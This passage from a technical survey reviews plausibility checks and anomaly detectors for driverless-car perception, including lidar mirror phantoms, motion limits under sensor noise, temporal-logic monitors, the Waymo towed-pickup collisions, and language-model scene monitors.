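Ikeda and colleagues recorded 24,412 labelled frames in ten places with large glass surfaces and trained a neural network to classify each peak in the lidar waveform as object, glass, ghost or noise. Removing the ghosts reduced false detections from ghosts by a factor of about 50. But commercial lidars typically do not output the waveform, so the team had to build their own system to read it from inside the sensor. Their network is trained on examples of ghosts, so it relies less on stated knowledge than the occlusion checks do.

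*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) uses the data that an ordinary lidar provides. In its recordings, a roadside mirror produced a phantom vehicle. CARLO missed all 191 phantoms in the comparison, and Shadow-Catcher could not distinguish them from real vehicles. The detector's confidence did not help either, reaching 0.705 for the phantom against a median of 0.70 for real objects.

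MirrorGuard looks for flat surfaces in each scan and applies three physical tests to the points that appear behind them:

- The straight line from the lidar to the point must pass through the surface, because the light came by way of the mirror.
- The surface must be opaque, so that the lidar cannot have seen the point directly.
- The object should look dark compared with other things at the same distance, because the light loses strength at each of its two reflections. The recorded phantoms were only 14 to 17 percent as bright as their surroundings.

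On nine recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3 percent of the phantom's points and wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. It took 59 milliseconds per scan on average, within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle.

MirrorGuard removes the phantom's points as well as the reported car because a planner may brake for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, whatever its class. In simulated drives with Autoware, an open-source driving system, the vehicle stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. In some of the runs without it, the software had already stopped classifying the phantom as a car, but the vehicle still stopped because of the remaining points, so deleting only the car from the object list would not have prevented the stop.

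The recordings all came from one site, with the vehicle moving at about 8 km/h. The method covers only flat, stationary mirrors, and it needs more than one frame because chance arrangements of points behind a flat surface are common. MirrorGuard requires a suspected phantom to appear in at least four scans and holds back the affected points in the meantime, so they reach the driving software about 0.7 seconds late. In ten simulated drives at 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in the two drives where the phantom appeared in only three scans.

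## Checking movement over time

A phantom car can be the right size, be on the road and contain enough lidar points, but still move in a way no real car can. Movement checks compare a track with how a real object can move. They need several frames, so noise and the tracker can affect the result.

### Limits on how a car can move

| Suspicious movement | What the check compares | Innocent explanations |
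|---|---|---|
| Position jump | The new position with the one expected from the last speed | The box shifts as more of the car comes into view |
| Excessive acceleration | The change in speed with the grip of the tyres | A collision |
| Sideways motion | The direction of travel with the heading | A skid, a towed vehicle |
| Turn too tight for the speed | The sideways acceleration with the grip of the tyres | A collision |
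| Sudden appearance or disappearance | The place where it happens with the edges of the sensor's view and possible hiding places | A car pulling out from behind a lorry |

Geissler and colleagues mention the check on tight turns as an example of one based on a model of the object. An object that moves at speed v along a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at

a = v² / r

A car turning at 20 m/s on a radius of 20 metres has a lateral acceleration of 20 m/s². The SUV in Tempe could brake at about 9 m/s² on average, and tyres grip about as well sideways as they do in braking. The reported turn therefore needs about twice the grip that ordinary tyres have on a dry road. With ordinary grip, a car at 20 m/s cannot turn on a radius much below 44 metres, and a car on a 20-metre radius cannot go much faster than 13 m/s.

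Braking and turning use the same tyre grip, so a check should limit their combined acceleration. *HERMES* (2026), a study of traffic conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, cleans its recorded tracks by removing vehicle observations with a combined acceleration above 9 m/s² or a speed above 20 m/s. For pedestrians the limits are 4 m/s² and 3 m/s. The speed limits may suit a study of one kind of junction, but on board a vehicle the 3 m/s limit would reject pedestrians who are running.

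The tracker often causes jumps in an object's position. *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing* (2026) found pedestrian tracks with speeds of up to 40 m/s in a system that estimated distance from single cameras. One cause of these impossible speeds was that the tracker had joined different real people into one track.

### Why noise defeats the obvious check

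The simplest way to measure acceleration uses three successive positions p₁, p₂ and p₃, separated by a time Δt:

a = (p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃) / Δt²

Suppose each position has an independent random error with a standard deviation σ. The variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient, which gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times σ². The standard deviation of the acceleration is therefore

√6 · σ / Δt²

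If position errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the acceleration calculated from three successive positions has a standard deviation of about 49 m/s², or five times the acceleration due to gravity. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a car driving at constant speed will appear to accelerate or brake at more than 9 m/s² in about 85 percent of frames.

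Acceleration has hardly any effect on position over a tenth of a second. In that time, a car braking at 10 m/s² falls only 5 centimetres behind where it would otherwise have been, and an error of 20 centimetres easily hides that. After a full second, the difference is 5 metres.

To avoid most false alarms, one could add three standard deviations to the limit of 9 m/s²:

| Time between positions | Time the check needs | Standard deviation | Limit with tolerance |
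|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 49 m/s² | 156 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 12 m/s² | 46 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 1 s | 2.0 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| 1 s | 2 s | 0.5 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² |

The impossible turn at 20 m/s² exceeds the limit only in the last two rows, so the check takes about a second to detect it. A car at 20 m/s travels about 20 metres in that time.

Fitting a smooth curve to all eleven positions in a one-second window reduces the standard deviation of the estimated acceleration to about 1.4 m/s², compared with 2.0 m/s² when using three positions. *HERMES* also takes speeds and accelerations from fitted curves instead of raw positions.

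Longer windows also blur short events. Suppose a box jumps 3 metres to the side and stays there. With positions 0.1 seconds apart, the jump looks like an acceleration of 300 m/s², which exceeds even the generous limit in the first row. With positions a second apart, it looks like 3 m/s², which is within the range of ordinary driving. It therefore makes sense to run two checks, one over a short interval to detect jumps and one over a long interval to check acceleration.

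Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several violations in a row. If a check gives a false alarm in 1 percent of frames, and the errors are independent, three in a row occur once in a million frames. At ten frames per second, waiting for the third violation delays the alarm by only 0.2 seconds. But a curve fitted to the last second shares most of its positions with the next curve, so one bad position can cause a run of false alarms. Some errors also last longer than any reasonable wait. As a car turns, for example, the lidar may first measure its rear and then its side, and the centre of its bounding box can drift even though the car follows a normal path.

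### What the tracking filter hides

Most checks receive tracks that a filter has already smoothed. Smoothing reduces noise, but it can also remove the jump that the check is meant to find.

A Kalman filter moves its prediction only part of the way towards the new measurement. If it moves a fifth of the way, a detection 3 metres off to the side shifts the track by 0.6 metres, and a check for jumps of more than a metre does not flag it. If the detection is too far from the prediction, the tracker may not match it to the track. It then starts a new track, so instead of jumping, the object seems to disappear in one place and appear in another.

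The better quantity to check is the residual, which is the difference between the measured position and the predicted one, before the filter corrects its estimate. Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues (2026), in *MotionSync*, use residuals in this way to decide which detections belong to which track. They split the residual r into a part along the direction of travel and a part across it, and reject a match if the part across exceeds

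d_max = max(d₀, γ · v · Δt)

The product v · Δt is the distance the object covers in one frame, and γ is the fraction of that distance the object may deviate sideways. The fixed minimum d₀ keeps noise from breaking up the tracks of parked cars. Objects that barely move have no reliable direction of travel, so the limits apply to the whole residual.

They also calculate the acceleration that would explain the residual r, which is 2r/Δt². Noise is a problem here too, since a residual of 0.2 metres at ten frames per second corresponds to 40 m/s². It therefore makes sense that an excessive acceleration counts against a match but does not rule it out.

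An earlier version of Ahuja and colleagues' tracker used a fixed limit, in metres, on how far an object could move sideways between frames. The limit worked on recordings with ten frames per second. On nuScenes, which has only two labelled frames per second, objects move five times as far between frames, and the tracker rejected many correct matches. Its score fell 8.5 to 9.8 points below that of the tracker it was based on, which scores 74. With the new limits it scored 75.2. Ahuja and colleagues did not test the same recordings at different frame rates, so they call the frame-rate explanation an inference, though the fivefold difference in movement supports it. A movement rule copied from one vehicle to another needs rechecking if the frame rates differ.

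Software can check tracks more thoroughly after a drive because it can also use later measurements, which a moving vehicle cannot wait for. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for road users at impossible positions in recorded data. It runs a Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother, which passes over the track forwards like a Kalman filter and then backwards, so that later measurements correct earlier estimates.

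Ahuja and colleagues use the same smoother on recordings and fill gaps in tracks afterwards. They discard a filled gap if the object would have needed an impossible acceleration to follow it. When they switched this test off, the number of broken tracks fell from 132 to 114 because the software filled more gaps. But some of the extra gaps were filled wrongly, so the number of tracks that switched from one object to another rose from 31 to 36.

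Motion checks cannot remove every ghost, even with hindsight. A detector that mistakes part of a wall for a parked car may do so in every frame, and the track then stands still just as a parked car would. To find such ghosts, Ahuja and colleagues use a second network that assigns a class to each lidar point, and they average how well these classes agree with the track over its lifetime. If the points fit another class better, their method changes the track's class instead of deleting the track, because a "car" may turn out to be a truck.

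### Objects that flicker

A car that disappears for a single frame and returns was almost certainly there all along. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned this into a rule with one adjustable number, a time T. Within any period of T seconds, an object may change between present and absent only once. An object that appears, disappears and appears again within that time violates the rule.

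Researchers applied two assertions, called "flicker" and "appear", to a detector's output for vehicles in night-time video of a street. Each assertion took 18 lines of code. With helper functions, flicker took 60 lines and appear took 35. The researchers inspected 50 random alarms from each. The detector had made a mistake in 96 percent of the flicker alarms and 88 percent of the appear alarms. In the remaining cases, the software had failed to recognise that two boxes belonged to the same vehicle. The assertions also found errors among the 6 percent of boxes with the highest confidence, which a monitor based on low confidence would have missed. The percentages of correct alarms don't measure how many errors the assertions missed.

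The flicker rule needs a high frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use it on nuScenes because two frames per second were too few. It also cannot help during the gap, because a disappearance can only be identified as a flicker once the object has returned. It is more useful for improving the detector. Kang and colleagues filled in the missing boxes from neighbouring frames and retrained the detector on 1,000 frames, three quarters of which had triggered the flicker assertion. The detector's average precision on the street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 percent without additional human labelling.

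*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the detector loses a stopped car ahead and does not find it again. The tracker keeps the car in its list for nine consecutive missed detections and then drops it. Five more misses lead to a crash. A check that reads only the tracks therefore has five frames to react, while a check that reads the detections has fourteen. Trackers should bridge short gaps, but this also hides the first missed detections from a check that reads only the tracks.

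A check can raise the alarm sooner if it tests whether the disappearance has an explanation. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) formulate the rule that if an object detected with high confidence disappears and was not near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. To test this, they look for a second box that overlaps the vanished object's last known box. They applied the rule to the labels of the KITTI recordings, which people had marked as the correct answers, and found inconsistent descriptions of hidden objects in 17 of 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the check found three cars with the wrong label in less than two seconds.

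*TRIM* (2026) looks for missed objects inside the neural network instead. It tracks simple statistics of the network's internal values over several frames, on the grounds that perception often fails gradually as an object becomes hidden or a sensor deteriorates. On nuScenes, it distinguished failures better than an otherwise identical monitor that used single frames. This suggests that checking over time helps even without an explicit rule about movement.

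### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Rules that span several frames easily become ambiguous in ordinary language. For example, "An object must not disappear suddenly" doesn't define "suddenly" or what counts as the same object. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) is a notation for stating such rules exactly. It can refer to each object's class, confidence and track number, and it has operators such as "always", "in the previous frame" and "at some later time". It can also store the time at which a rule begins to apply, so that a later part of the rule can set a deadline, such as one second later.

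TQTL cannot refer to the areas that boxes cover, so it cannot state that an object must not "teleport" across the image. An extension called spatio-temporal quality logic, or STQL, adds positions, areas and overlaps. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that monitors rules in both notations while the perception software is running. One of their rules, slightly simplified, is

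∀ id₁: ( P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ inside(id₁) ) → previous( ∃ id₂: id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7 )

The formula means that for every object in the current frame, if its confidence is above 0.8 and it is well inside the image, then the previous frame contained an object with the same track number and a confidence above 0.7. The symbol ∀ stands for "for every", ∃ for "there is", ∧ for "and", and P for the confidence. The condition "inside" abbreviates four comparisons with the edges of the image, which require STQL. This condition prevents alarms about objects that have just entered the image.

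Their other rule covers jumps by requiring an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent of its area. This rule depends on the frame rate too. If a car 4.5 metres long crosses in front of a stationary camera at 10 m/s, it moves one metre between frames at ten frames per second, and the boxes overlap by 78 percent. At two frames per second, it moves five metres and the boxes don't overlap.

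Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in the CARLA simulator with a common object detector and tracker. In one scene a cyclist crosses a dark road. In another, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the street. They measured the average computing time per frame, in microseconds:

| Objects in the frame | Consistent detections | Overlapping boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 |
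| 10 | 540 | 630 |

Even the longest time is less than a hundredth of the interval between frames at ten frames per second. But doubling the number of objects from five to ten increased the time by a factor of 27 to 39, so it is unclear whether the tool could keep up on a street with fifty objects. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not report how many perception errors the rules caught. The pedestrian scene also shows a weakness of the first rule, because a real person who steps out from behind a car may be absent from one frame and clearly visible in the next.

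A formula can include exceptions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who use a related notation, write a rule that the confidence in an object must not fall by more than 10 percent within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below ten per second. Another of their rules requires every new object to receive a class within one second and then keep it. The alternating classes in Tempe would have violated that rule, and so does a detector's output on a short KITTI sequence, in which a cyclist becomes a pedestrian within 0.08 seconds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule so that the object must have the right class in, for example, four of five frames.

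Rules about the future bring back the problem of delay. If an object's class must stay the same for the next second, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as it happens but must wait the full second to confirm that there was none. Monitors on board a vehicle therefore work best with rules about the past. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks such rules directly from camera images. A network estimates how clearly each condition holds, and the method calibrates these estimates on recorded examples to keep the error rate within a chosen limit. One calibration covers a family of rules, so engineers can change a rule without retraining the monitor. The limit held in tests on Waymo driving data, but such guarantees generally apply only to scenes similar to those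 used for calibration.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write rules about a neural network's internal representation of sensor data instead of about named objects and measured distances. This avoids translating images into facts such as "the car is in the lane", a step that can introduce errors. They tested the method on robots that handle objects, not on vehicles. Its disadvantage for plausibility checks is that nobody can compare a region in such a representation with a law of physics.

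### Movement that does not fit the class

A track can stay within every limit for a car and still be implausible for the reported class, as with the "pedestrian" at 20 m/s. In *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), Man, Muller and colleagues presented PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's motion fits its reported class. They designed it to detect attacks that trick a camera into misclassifying a car, for example with a picture on its back, but it also applies to accidental errors.

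PercepGuard uses only the position, height and width of an object's bounding box in each frame, not the object's appearance. It passes these values to a recurrent neural network, which updates its internal state with every new box. The network then classifies the sequence as a car, bus, truck, bicycle or pedestrian. If this class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

On real driving videos without attacks, the check gave false alarms for 5 percent of the objects. It needed about five frames to reach this accuracy. Man and colleagues equate five frames with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but their videos had only five frames per second, so the five frames spanned almost a second. At 30 frames per second, the boxes would move much less between frames, and five frames might not be enough.

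PercepGuard detected more than 99 percent of attacks that made the detector classify a car as a person, when the attacker didn't take PercepGuard into account. Detection fell to 86 percent when the attacker knew about PercepGuard and could also distort the shape of the box. Cars and people can be hard to distinguish by their movement because a camera records only relative movement. The box of a car ahead hardly moves when the vehicle follows it at a constant distance, and neither does the box of a person standing in front of the vehicle when it is stopped. Man and colleagues therefore added the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object to the check. Detection then reached 99 percent in simulation. Part of the improvement may come from using simulated instead of real videos, but the vehicle's own speed clearly mattered, because detection fell to 85 percent when the attacker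 could falsify that speed as well.

They also mounted a screen on the back of a vehicle and drove behind it, and in other runs projected images onto it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a reasonable speed for a pedestrian. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work by combining several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects.

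PercepGuard is only partly a plausibility check. Its network learned how objects usually move instead of using explicitly stated limits, so it can flag a movement that is unusual but possible. For example, a detector may reasonably classify someone on an electric scooter as a person, but the rider moves much more like a bicycle.

### The towed truck in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The tow truck was driving along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, the relative speeds were low, and nobody was hurt.

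Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo's recall report to the regulator adds that the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were at a large steering angle, so the vehicle did not swing into line behind the tow truck. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

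The pickup's motion was physically possible, with its wheels rolling in the direction of travel while its body pointed elsewhere. A check can measure the angle β between an object's heading and its direction of travel, then calculate its sideways speed as v · sin β, where v is the object's speed. At an illustrative 10 m/s and 20 degrees, the sideways speed is 3.4 m/s, far more than in ordinary driving. A hard rule against sideways motion would have marked the pickup as implausible, and a vehicle that deleted implausible objects from its perception would have deleted a real truck in its own lane.

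Waiting for more frames would not have helped. Noise in the heading averages out over time, but the pickup really was at an angle throughout, so a longer window would only have increased the check's confidence in the wrong result. An angle that stays the same for several seconds is a sign that the object is real and unusual, although a badly aligned sensor could also produce one.

Some trackers would have hidden the mismatch. For moving objects, Ahuja and colleagues replace the measured heading with one based on the direction of travel, which is normally more reliable, though they note that slow and articulated vehicles remain difficult. For the pickup, this would have turned the box parallel to the lane. A truck 5.8 metres long and 2 metres wide takes up about 3.9 metres of the road's width at an angle of 20 degrees, but only 2 metres when straight. The corrected box would have looked plausible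 but left out the part of the truck that was in the way.

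## Running anomaly detection beside the plausibility check

The towed pickup in Phoenix was physically possible, so a sound plausibility check would have accepted it. An anomaly detector could have flagged it, because trucks rarely travel at an angle to their heading. The detector needs only a model of what is normal and a measure of how far an observation departs from it, so nobody would have had to write a rule about towing first.

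### Reconstruction, prediction, distance and confidence

*Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes several measures for detecting anomalies, and each misses certain kinds.

One measure is *reconstruction error*, the difference between an image and a neural network's copy of it. The network compresses the image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from that list. If it has trained only on ordinary street scenes, it should rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, so the error should be large where they appear. The method can miss a strange object if the network is powerful enough to rebuild it well, and it can wrongly flag ordinary objects that a weak network fails to rebuild. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist is missing from the rebuilt street.

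The detector also needs a threshold for the error. SelfOracle, which Bogdoll and colleagues cover in their earlier survey, fits a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceeds it. With a share of 0.1 percent and ten frames per second, the detector raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

A detector that uses *prediction error* forecasts the next camera image from the previous ones and compares the forecast with the actual image. A child who suddenly runs into the road produces a large error. An object that lies still, however strange, or a phantom that keeps a steady distance is easy to predict and therefore produces only a small error.

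Other detectors measure *distance or density in a feature space*. They convert each image or track into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar inputs lie close together. An input is anomalous if it lies far from the training examples or where there are few of them. But the distance does not show why an input differs. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that separated clean roads from damaged ones almost perfectly. However, the clean and damaged roads came from two collections with different cameras, and Runwal and colleagues concluded that the detector had learned to distinguish the collections rather than recognize damage.

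*Model confidence* needs the least extra computation of these measures, because the perception network already computes it. The detector raises an alarm when confidence is low, so it misses errors that the network makes with high confidence, as when Cheng and colleagues' network classified pictures of clothing as digits. A slower version runs the network several times with random parts switched off and raises an alarm if the answers vary.

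Lists of anomaly detectors sometimes include plausibility checks. The earlier survey covers a method for removing the radar ghosts that appear when a guardrail reflects the signal. Such a ghost appears at almost the same range as the real vehicle, while the ranges of two real vehicles usually differ much more. The method therefore treats two objects at nearly equal range as a vehicle and its ghost. It uses a model of how radar waves reflect, not a model of normal traffic.

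### From recorded tracks to an alarm

Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, built a detector that works on tracks, as most movement checks do. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, a way of training a network by hiding part of its input. The detector works as follows:

1. A lidar-based detector and tracker process the nuScenes recordings, which consist of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each at two frames per second. This gives 18,253 tracks for training and 3,841 for testing. Each track contains an object's position, speed and heading in at least eight frames.
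2. The software blanks out four frames of each training track. A network called the encoder turns what remains into features, 32 numbers per frame. A smaller network uses these to predict the features of the missing frames.
3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete track and supplies the features that the prediction should match. Training reduces the difference between the two. Nobody has to label any anomalies.
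4. After training, the encoder processes complete tracks. For each of the 32 numbers, the software keeps only the highest value over time, so every track becomes a single point in a space with 32 dimensions.
5. An outlier detector compares each new point with the training points. Fertig and colleagues mainly used one that measures angles. Seen from a point inside a cloud, the other points lie in all directions, but seen from a point far outside, they all lie in roughly the same direction. If the angles vary too little, the detector raises an alarm.

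Fertig and colleagues knew of no public driving data with labelled errors in tracks, so they made their own. They added about 5 m/s to an object's speed in a single frame and tested the detector on equal numbers of altered and unaltered tracks. The table shows the probability that an altered track gets a higher anomaly score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing:

| Outlier detector | On the raw tracks | On the encoder's features |
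|---|---|---|
| Angles to other points | 0.594 | 0.877 |
| Density compared with the neighbours' | 0.521 | 0.861 |
| Likelihood under five overlapping bell curves | 0.698 | 0.791 |

The same outlier detectors are much weaker without the encoder. Their usefulness on the road depends on the threshold. With angles, a threshold that flags 1 percent of normal tracks detects 23.4 percent of the altered ones, and one that flags 5 percent detects 52.9 percent. Detecting 95 percent of the altered tracks would require flagging more than half of the normal ones.

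The recordings last about 5.6 hours and contain about 22,000 tracks, or roughly 4,000 per hour. Even the strictest of these thresholds would therefore produce about 40 false alarms per hour. If one track in 1,000 had such a speed error, there would be four errors per hour, and the detector would find one of them. Fertig and colleagues intend the detector to flag tracks for later analysis, for example by the manufacturer, and not to intervene in driving.

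A simple rule might do better on this particular error. The alteration changed the reported speed but not the positions, so the two no longer agree. With position errors of 0.2 metres, a speed calculated from two positions half a second apart has a standard deviation of

√2 · 0.2 / 0.5 ≈ 0.57 m/s

Hard braking at 9 m/s² adds a difference of up to 2.25 m/s even when the track is correct, because the positions give the average speed over the half second and the track gives the speed at its end. A rule that allows for this and for three standard deviations of noise could reject any difference above 4 m/s. An error of 5 m/s would usually exceed that limit, and false alarms would be rare if the noise is this small. Fertig and colleagues did not compare their detector with such a rule. The rule only works if someone has anticipated this kind of error.

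### A mattress and two overlapping cars

Suppose a mattress has fallen off a van and lies flat on a motorway. It is solid, rests on the road and does not move, so it breaks no physical rule. The perception software may have no class for mattresses and so leave it out of the object list. A plausibility check on that list then has no entry for the mattress to examine, and only the anomaly detector can flag it.

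It can do so because that patch does not look like road. JSR-Net, a detector in the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, learns to rebuild the road surface well and everything else badly, so an obstacle shows up as a region with a large error. For lidar, the survey describes a network that first assigns points to known classes and then groups the leftover points into unknown objects.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) presents a detector that needs no additional training and combines a large pretrained network's confidence with distances estimated from a single camera. It did well on two test datasets in which most of the unfamiliar objects were on the road. It did worse on a third, which also had them on sidewalks, in vegetation and in the sky, because it searches only the drivable area. That limit doesn't matter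 for a mattress lying on the road. But this kind of detector can report little more than the presence of something unfamiliar, and it would help the vehicle to know whether the object is a mattress or a flattened cardboard box.

Two cars whose boxes overlap are the opposite case, since each looks normal on its own. Suppose the perception software reports them in the same lane, each 4.5 metres long and travelling at 14 m/s, with their centres 2 metres apart. The detector by Fertig and colleagues turns each track into a separate point, so neither car's score depends on where the other car is.

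An overlap rule rejects the pair because the boxes share 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 metres of their length, far more than any sensible tolerance. The rule needs only one frame and no training data. It does not show which detection is wrong, and often both boxes will belong to the same real car.

An anomaly detector could learn what normal pairs of objects look like, but a frame with 25 objects contains 300 pairs. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent per pair, the detector would raise an average of three false alarms per frame. Scoring the scene as a whole does not help much either. One detector in the survey learns how many objects of each class a scene usually contains, but in busy traffic one extra car hardly changes the count.

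### Asking a language model about the scene

Both monitors can fail to flag a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, because the sign has a normal shape and a network is likely to classify it with high confidence. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies, meaning familiar things in a combination that misleads the vehicle. It mentions Tesla cars that braked for stop signs on billboards and reacted to traffic lights that a truck was carrying.

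Their monitor describes the scene in words and gives the description to a language model. The prompt contains worked examples with four questions about each object. The first, "Is this common to see while driving?", concerns normality. The others are whether the object can influence the vehicle's behaviour, whether the vehicle can drive safely in its presence, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

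One worked example is a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. According to the example answer, a balloon is a reasonable thing to carry, but the pedestrian is still an anomaly because the vehicle could mistake the balloon for a green light. The verdict depends more on this possible confusion than on rarity. A plausibility check tests whether the object could exist as described, which none of the four questions covers.

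Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 short drives in the CARLA simulator, with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and objects such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane. Twice per second, an object detector listed what was in view, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early large language model, judged the list. They compared it with a distance in feature space and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the vehicle's own object detector is. They also tested whether each method could find that detector's mistakes:

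| | Semantic anomalies found | False alarms | Detector mistakes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Feature distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |

The language model found nearly twice as many semantic anomalies as the feature distance, at almost the same rate of false alarms. But the 92 percent detection rate makes the monitor look better than it is, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. The monitor gets ten attempts at an anomaly that stays in view for five seconds. If it raised alarms at random in 12 percent of observations, the false alarm rate in these drives, it would still catch the anomaly 72 percent of the time.

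The language model did worse than random alarms at flagging the detector's mistakes. It received only a verbal description from a separate object detector, so it had no access to the boxes being checked. This kind of monitor can therefore supplement a plausibility check but not replace it.

Wrong verdicts on semantic anomalies came mainly from the description. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model found every anomaly, and false alarms fell to 8 percent. Ambiguous wording also misled the model, which flagged a "house on the sidewalk", apparently because it took the phrase to mean that the house was blocking the way. In two cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict, which would not happen with a written rule about overlap.

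*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of simulated scene but scored every frame separately. It compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a method that uses no language. This method relies on DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images, which divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The method compares each patch with patches from stored images of ordinary drives and flags any that has no close match. Another version averages the numbers for each object's patches and compares whole objects. Both versions discard small isolated regions, which are usually noise.

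| | False alarms | All anomalies | Traffic lights on trucks | Stop signs on billboards | Strange objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 33% | 30% | 12% | 62% |
| Patches | 36% | 36% | 37% | 4% | 57% |
| Whole objects | 17% | 44% | 54% | 17% | 37% |

The patch version flagged the same share of frames with and without an anomaly, so overall it did no better than chance. It mainly flagged things that looked new. In one frame it marked a Tesla Cybertruck, which did not appear in the ordinary drives, but not the traffic light that the truck was carrying. Comparing whole objects worked better for the trucks, but every method missed most of the billboards. A stop sign on a billboard is strange because of how its parts relate, and the parts themselves are all in the store already.

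#### Faster models and unwritten rules

Runwal and colleagues made a model of this kind fast enough to run in a vehicle. They used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which accepts video directly, so no separate detector has to describe the scene. They reduced the time per frame from about 25 seconds to half a second by storing the model's weights with fewer bits and speeding up the computation. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of compression. With one four-bit format, the model did well on still images but found only 10.6 percent of anomalies in video.

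They define an anomaly as a violated constraint rather than an improbable observation. Their constraints include that the drivable area contains no unexpected objects and that road signs do not move. This sounds like a plausibility check, but in the short prompt they give as representative, the model only has to determine whether the scene "violates normal driving expectations". The limits, tolerances and exceptions are then inside the network, where engineers cannot look them up or correct them as they could in a written rule.

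A vehicle can also behave correctly in an unusual scene, so Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge the vehicle's response. A model processes the early part of a video and determines what the vehicle should do, such as continue or stop. It then compares this with how the vehicle moved. For example, stopping for a stop sign on a billboard is an anomaly because the vehicle should drive past it.

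On 235 artificially generated clips, the method found 77 percent of the wrong responses and raised false alarms on 12 percent of the correct ones. When the same model judged each clip in a single step, it found 54 percent and raised false alarms on 7 percent. Adejumo and colleagues give more detail on a variant in which people had marked the moment of decision in each clip. It found 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are more dangerous. It took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip. A car at 20 m/s travels more than 900 metres in that time, so for now the method is suited to analysing recorded drives.

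### Physical plausibility without written rules

The methods described so far that need no written rules all look for what is unusual. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) instead try to recognise what is physically impossible, again without stating any physics. They use four networks trained only on still images to turn each frame of a video into a list of features, which traces a path through feature space as the video plays. The idea is that natural movement gives a smooth path, while an impossible event, such as a ball passing through a wall, makes the path jump or bend.

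Five numbers describe the path that the features follow from frame to frame: how much the step length varies, how sharply the path turns on average, how much the turning varies, how large the acceleration along the path is, and how far a linear forecast misses the next point. The acceleration is calculated from three successive frames, as it is for a car, but it uses features instead of positions, so it has no unit and no physical limit.

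The tests consist of pairs of videos that differ in one respect, which makes one of them impossible. The task is to say which. LikePhys has 650 pairs with scenes such as colliding balls, flowing liquids and hanging cloth. IntPhys2 has 506 pairs that test, for example, whether objects continue to exist while something hides them. Guessing would be right half the time:

| | LikePhys | IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
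| Best earlier method | 56.4% | 57.5% |
| GEOPHYS with one network | 78–81% | 59–62% |
| GEOPHYS, majority of four networks | 90.9% | 77.5% |
| GEOPHYS, most confident of four networks | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

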